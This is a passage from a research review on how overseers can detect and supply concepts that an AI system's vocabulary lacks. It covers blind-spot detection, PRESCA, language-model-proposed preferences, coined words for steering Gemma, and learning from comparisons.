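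The closest related work on preferences is *Discovering Blind Spots in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues, 2018). It describes a self-driving agent trained in a simulator without ambulances. On a real road, the agent can't distinguish situations with an ambulance from those without one, so it drives on in both. In the paper's method, a person marks the agent's actions as acceptable or unacceptable. A single "unacceptable" is enough to mark everything that looks the same to the agent as a blind spot, but many "acceptable" marks don't rule one out, because the bad case may not have come up yet. If an ambulance is present in 2% of the situations that look alike, 50 random checks will all miss it 36% of the time.

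The method predicts blind spots in situations nobody has checked by assuming that they correlate with something the agent can detect, such as the size of a vehicle. It did better than simpler methods in two games, using simulated feedback. It looks for gaps in what the agent can perceive, which are harder to fix than gaps in its vocabulary.

Developers of automated judges similarly look for pairs of answers that their criteria fail to separate. *CriterAlign* (2026), a method for predicting which of two pieces of code people prefer, refines its criteria in response to ties. It reached 66.3%, compared with at most 55.0% for an earlier method that scored each answer separately. But it also made several other changes, so the result doesn't show how much refining the criteria this way helped.

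### Gaps that each test misses

| Gap | Failure to explain | Completeness score | Identical descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| A cause that affects many decisions | Found if a user asks about the right action | Usually found | Missed unless people mind its effects |
| A cause that a listed concept tracks closely | Usually missed | Usually missed | Usually missed |
| A cause that affects few decisions | Found if a user asks about one of them | Usually missed | Usually missed |
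| A preference that most people share | Missed | Missed | Found if it affects enough pairs |
| A preference that only one overseer has | Missed | Missed | Found only by asking that overseer again |
| A preference about something the recordings don't show | Missed | Missed | Missed |

Estimates of how closely a concept tracks a cause, or of how many pairs a preference affects, depend on which situations the tests cover. With 300 pairs and three people, the number of chance agreements typically varies by 7 or 8 either way. A preference that affects 3% of the pairs adds about 7 agreements, so it would usually go unnoticed. An overseer who suspects a particular danger should choose pairs that differ in it rather than sample at random, but this only helps with gaps they can already imagine.

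When a person corrects a robot that has no concept for what they meant, situational confidence β tends to fall, so a drop in β is another clue to an unnamed preference. This clue, too, comes only from situations that have already occurred. If every path over a person in the workshop were also long, people could compare every pair of paths and find nothing wrong until someone moved a bench and opened a short path over a colleague's head.

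## What can be done once a concept is found to be missing?

An overseer who suspects a gap can teach the system the missing concept, have a language model guess it, coin a new word, or give feedback that needs no words. Which of these they can use depends mostly on how much they already know about what is missing. A side channel for unnamed information may improve decisions, but it gives the overseer nothing to adjust.

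| Remedy | What the overseer must be able to do | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Teach the concept | Name it and recognise examples | A few hundred labels |
| Have a language model propose it | Act differently when it matters, and judge the proposal | Some demonstrations, and the risk of a wrong guess |
| Coin a word | Supply answers with and without the property | Up to a few thousand examples, and people have to learn the word |
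| Avoid words | Say which of two behaviours is better | Dozens or hundreds of comparisons, and no readable result |

### Teaching the concept from examples

The ladder user is an easy case because they can say "storage area" and recognise one in a picture. To train a classifier for this concept, the system needs pictures of the agent inside and outside the storage area. It could show the user random states and ask about each, but if the agent were in the storage area in 2% of states (an invented figure), finding 100 positive examples would take about 5,000 questions.

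PRESCA, the system that Soni and colleagues built, needs far fewer because it also asks the user how the new concept relates to a known one. Here, the agent must be in the storage area to pick up a broken ladder. The system then takes these steps:

1. The agent moves at random until has_broken_ladder changes from false to true. It must have been in the storage area just before, so the system saves that earlier state as a positive example without asking anyone. It collects 40 of these.
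2. The agent takes short random walks from the saved states. It will often still be in the storage area a step or two later, so the system asks the user about these states until it has 100 positive examples.
3. The system asks about states from all over the map, most of which are negative, until it has 200 negative examples.
4. It trains a classifier on the labelled pictures and adds in_storage_area to the vocabulary.
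5. It deducts 2 points whenever the classifier detects the storage area, and retrains the agent.

The agent spends at least two steps inside the storage area to collect a broken ladder, so it now loses at least 4 points to gain a 2-point bonus. After 303 questions, the retrained agent delivered its ladder and stayed out of the storage area on all ten maps, while the agent trained on the original rewards did so on none.

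The task is harder if the user can link the storage area to a known concept only through other unknown ones. Suppose the vocabulary contains has_ladder but not has_broken_ladder. The system must first learn has_broken_ladder, but a rough classifier is enough because it is only used to find examples of the storage area. The user draws a box around the relevant part of 15 pictures, and the system labels other pictures by whether they contain a similar patch. If the classifier finds too few good examples, the system goes back to asking for labels. With one such intermediate concept, the user answered 381 questions and drew 15 boxes. With two, the user answered 382 questions and drew 30 boxes. Without the boxes, the same results took 527 questions with one intermediate concept and 689 with two.

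Answering 303 questions at five seconds each would take about 25 minutes, and later users could use the concept without labelling anything. But the "user" was a program that never gave a wrong answer, and the storage area was a green patch on a small grid. Soni and colleagues didn't report how many questions random sampling would have needed, so it's unknown how many their method saved.

The causal link may be hard to supply in other settings. In the paint workshop, passing over a person doesn't cause "short", "slow" or "level", so the overseer would have no link to offer and the system would need another way to find likely examples. More fundamentally, PRESCA can't help someone who has only a vague sense that something is wrong, because the user must first name the concept.

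### Having a language model propose the concept

People often act on preferences they don't mention. In a test from *Preference-Conditioned Language-Guided Abstraction* (Peng, Bobu and colleagues, 2024), a person steered a robot to a bin under the instruction "throw away the can". They drove it straight over a shirt on the floor but around a power drill, though the instruction mentioned neither object.

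The system in that paper reduces each scene to the features that seem relevant to the instruction. If two scenes end up with the same features but the person's demonstrations differ by more than a set amount, the system infers a hidden preference. This resembles the test with identical descriptions, except that the evidence comes from what people do. The system then gives GPT-4 both scenes and asks which preferences could explain the difference and how likely each is. If one preference is clearly the most likely, the system adopts it and selects the relevant features again. If the probabilities are too evenly spread, it asks the person.

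Peng and colleagues first tested the guesses alone on a simulated robot arm with nine hidden preferences, such as picking up only ripe tomatoes or keeping food away from a hot stove. The arm tended to succeed more often with the guessed preference than with the instruction alone, but the difference was statistically significant for only four of the nine. The researchers had also chosen preferences that most people share, which a language model is most likely to guess.

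The system's guesses were more evenly spread for personal preferences, such as a favourite food, so it asked about them. Robots trained on the answers of 12 participants did better than robots trained on guesses. The participants also found stating a preference in their own words less tiring and frustrating than editing a list of features, which the researchers admit is unsurprising.

Demonstrations with a drill were enough to make the real robot avoid a laptop, which it had not encountered in training. Its failures came mostly from the software that describes the scene, which sometimes detected an object but couldn't name it well. So guessing the right concept doesn't ensure that the robot can recognize it in a scene.

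*Adaptive Language-Guided Abstraction from Contrastive Explanations* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes a second system, in which the language model also writes the grounding. The system compares a person's demonstration with the best path under the robot's current reward function. GPT-4o names a feature that could explain the difference and writes code to compute it from the robot's raw data. The robot then learns new weights, and the cycle repeats until the two paths are close enough. On a scale from 0 for the worst possible path to 1 for the best, the resulting reward functions scored at least 0.99 in three grid worlds when the goal moved, and 0.90 for a robot arm that had to keep a coffee cup away from a laptop.

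The paper presents this as a way to recognise missing features without human input. In the simulations, however, the stopping rule compared the two paths on the true features, including any the robot still lacked. Nobody has a full list of the true features outside a simulation, and the paper says the ideal judge would be a person watching the robot.

A proposed concept can also fit the demonstrations by accident, as "avoid the laptop" did when people were protecting their own bodies. But a proposed concept has a name, so a person can read it and object. *GRACE* (Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues, 2025) extends this to the whole reward function by having a language model write it as code from expert demonstrations. An overseer who can program could then look for the line that penalises the wrong thing.

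### Coining a word

Sometimes neither the overseer nor a language model has a word for what is missing. Hewitt and colleagues expect this to be common because people and machines categorize the world differently. They argue that even a familiar label can mislead. Researchers at OpenAI found a "sentiment neuron", a single unit in a network that tracked whether a text was positive or negative. What it tracks probably differs in systematic ways from what people mean by sentiment, and a new name would remind people to find out how.

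One objection to new words is that existing ones are enough, since a long description can express a new idea. Hewitt and colleagues accept that this may be possible but reply that a description is hard to reuse. For example, it would be hard to talk about houses if people had to describe one every time. Another objection is that larger models will come to share human concepts. Hewitt and colleagues think that superhuman systems will diverge further, because they will do things that people don't yet know how to do. The first reply seems stronger, though it only supports new words as a convenience and doesn't show that people need them.

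Their method relies on the fact that a language model represents each word, or piece of a word, as a list of numbers called its embedding. A researcher adds a new word, w, and puts it into prompts such as "Give me a w answer". Each prompt comes with a chosen answer that has the desired property and a rejected one that lacks it. Training then finds

the embedding of w that minimises the average loss(prompt, chosen answer, rejected answer),

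where the loss falls as the model becomes more likely to give the chosen answer and less likely to give the rejected one. Nothing else in the model changes, so it behaves exactly as before when nobody uses the word. An overseer could therefore express an unnamed preference by sorting answers, without defining what the good ones have in common.

In one experiment, researchers asked Gemma, an open language model from Google, for answers of either 400 to 600 words or 600 to 1,000 words. None of its answers to the test questions fell within the requested range. When the researchers replaced "ensure" in the request with a trained word, many more answers did.

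Another experiment asked Gemma to guess a number from 1 to 9. Random guessing would find the right number within ten attempts 69% of the time. Gemma kept choosing 5 or 7, so it would find the number only about 20% of the time even with 100 attempts. A new word, trained to elicit an answer different from Gemma's last, made its guesses much more varied. These experiments show that a coined word can make a model follow a request it otherwise handles badly, but not that such words can express what English can't, since English already has words for length and variety.

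A coined word can also help when a cause has no name. Hewitt and colleagues trained a new word on answers that Gemma had rated highly. Asking for answers with a lot of this quality produced effusive prose, and in one example, asking for the opposite produced a refusal to give a recipe for tiramisu. On average, Gemma rated the first kind 3.8 out of 5 and the second 3.2. The gap is small, but it shows that the word captured some of what Gemma was rating.

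Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues tested the method more widely in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (2025). They trained words for seven properties, including flattery and wrong answers, on 2,100 examples each. On average, a word moved Gemma 92% of the way from its usual behaviour to that of the training examples, although the word for long answers moved it only 36% of the way. For five more complex concepts, coined words worked about as well as English descriptions.

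A coined word helped most clearly when the goal was an answer that a stronger model, Gemini, rates as more probable than its own usual answer, a property with no everyday name. Gemma produced such answers 67% of the time when the prompt used the coined word and 28% of the time when it contained five examples instead. When the goal was a short answer, the examples worked better, succeeding 92% of the time compared with 74% for a coined word.

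Training a word also takes little compute. Park, Ramamurthi and Terry (2025), in *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering*, found that coined words steered a model better than LoRA, a common compute-saving method of retraining, when both used the same data and settings.

### Can people learn the new words?

An overseer who wants to use a coined word could start by asking the model what it means. Gemma described its word for wrong answers as "a lack of complete, coherent, or meaningful answers", although nobody had trained it on a definition. In their 2025 follow-up, Hewitt and colleagues checked such descriptions by putting each one into the prompt in place of the word and measuring whether the model behaved the same way. Longer descriptions, which Gemini compiled from Gemma's answers to a questionnaire, had 83% of the intended effect on average,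 compared with 25% for the first one-word synonym Gemma gave.

A description can pass this check and still mislead a person. Gemma offered "lack" as a synonym for its word for single-sentence answers. Asking for "a lack answer" cut Gemma's average answer from 43 sentences to 16 and also shortened Gemini's answers, but a human reader wouldn't expect either effect. The compiled description of wrong answers included requests for random words and misspellings, among other things. It raised the score for wrongness more than the training examples had, perhaps because it produced nonsense where the examples contained ordinary errors. Park and colleagues also report that a model asked about a coined word sometimes replies with more invented words.

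A coined word may also mean little to models other than the one that learned it. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) tested a trained word on models before any further training. The ordinary English label for a reckless trait made a reckless answer at least 50 times more likely relative to its alternative. The trained word made it at most five times more likely on one model and had no effect on another. An overseer might therefore have to check a word's meaning again after each update.

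The best evidence that people can learn machine concepts comes from chess. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) searched for new ideas in AlphaZero, a program that taught itself the game. They looked for patterns in its internal data that were linked to plans of several moves, and kept those that contained information absent from human games and that another AI system could learn from examples. Four grandmasters then solved puzzles based on these ideas, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and tried new puzzles.

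Their scores rose from 0% to 42%, 33% to 58%, 25% to 42%, and 38% to 44%. These percentages correspond to 12 puzzles per round for three of the players and 16 for the fourth, who solved just one more puzzle in the second round. Together, the four went from 13 correct out of 52 to 24. There was no comparison group, so practice or easier puzzles may account for some of the gain. One player found AlphaZero's move in a puzzle before studying the idea behind it, then missed the move in a later puzzle on the same idea.

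Hewitt and colleagues cite this study as evidence that people can learn alien concepts. It is encouraging, but the pupils were grandmasters, among the best players in the world, and Schut and colleagues deliberately relied on their ability to generalise from examples so that they wouldn't need new words. One idea involved provoking a small weakness in the opponent's pawns that would later make a queen sacrifice work. A grandmaster who saw the solution could explain the point of the move, but that is different from having a name for the general idea and using it to correct a machine.

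A direct test would teach people a coined word and ask them to predict where it applies. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (2025) proposes this kind of test for machine concepts in general, with people's answers scored against the machine's own classifications. For corrections, researchers would also need to check that people choose the word when it fits their objection.

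### Feedback without words

Someone who can't name a preference, even with a coined word, can still compare clips of behaviour. A reward function trained on those comparisons takes the clips as input, not a list of concepts, so it can learn the unnamed preference if the clips show what matters.

The main drawback is the number of comparisons needed. Guan, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2022), in *Relative Behavioral Attributes*, tried to reduce it with slider-like controls. A user watches a simulated robot walk and asks for softer movement or smaller steps. The system learns each attribute beforehand from clips its builders have ranked by that attribute. It uses the same formula as Christiano and colleagues' method, but the score measures an attribute, such as softness, instead of how much someone likes the movement. A reward function then favours behaviour whose scores are close to the user's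 target. Each "more" or "less" can halve the range in which the target lies, so four replies can narrow it to a sixteenth.

The researchers set 20 target behaviours in each of four tasks. The sliders reached 55% to 100% of the targets, depending on the version, and took an average of 2.5 to 12.2 rounds of feedback when they succeeded. Learning from comparisons took an average of 85 to 162 comparisons in three tasks. In the fourth, a crawling snake, it reached only 5% of the targets within 500 comparisons.

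The yes-or-no format explains only part of this difference. In the three tasks with averages, the targets varied in two attributes with five to ten distinguishable levels each, which gives at most 100 combinations. Seven perfectly chosen comparisons could pick out one of them. The learner probably needed so many more because it also had to discover which aspects of the behaviour mattered, which the sliders already specified.

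That advantage disappears when the concept is missing. Guan and colleagues defined every target by the attributes the sliders controlled, so they never tested a preference that had no slider. A user who finds the robot's walk menacing, but has sliders only for softness and step size, is again limited to a fixed vocabulary. They could add a slider by ordering clips from least to most menacing, without having to define the word or link it to a known concept. Learning two attributes at once took about 200 labelled clips. In the walking task, the effort saved would make up for that work by the third user, if labelling a clip takes as much effort as making a comparison. Even then, a slider may not reach every setting. In one case, the system couldn't make the robot walk more softly while it was taking large steps.

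An overseer can't read a reward function learned from comparisons. Suppose the ladder user always prefers clips in which the agent walks around the storage area, which is green in the pictures. The network may have learned to avoid the storage area, anything green, or one corner of the map. All three rules could produce the same choices on the clips the user saw. The user could watch the agent on new maps, but they would have to suspect that colour or position might be the problem to choose a map that reveals it.

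It may therefore make sense to record the unnamed preference with comparisons first, then have a person or a language model propose concepts to explain it. If in_storage_area is the right concept, adding it to the vocabulary should make it possible to reproduce choices that the old concepts could not, including on new maps where the storage area has a different colour and location.
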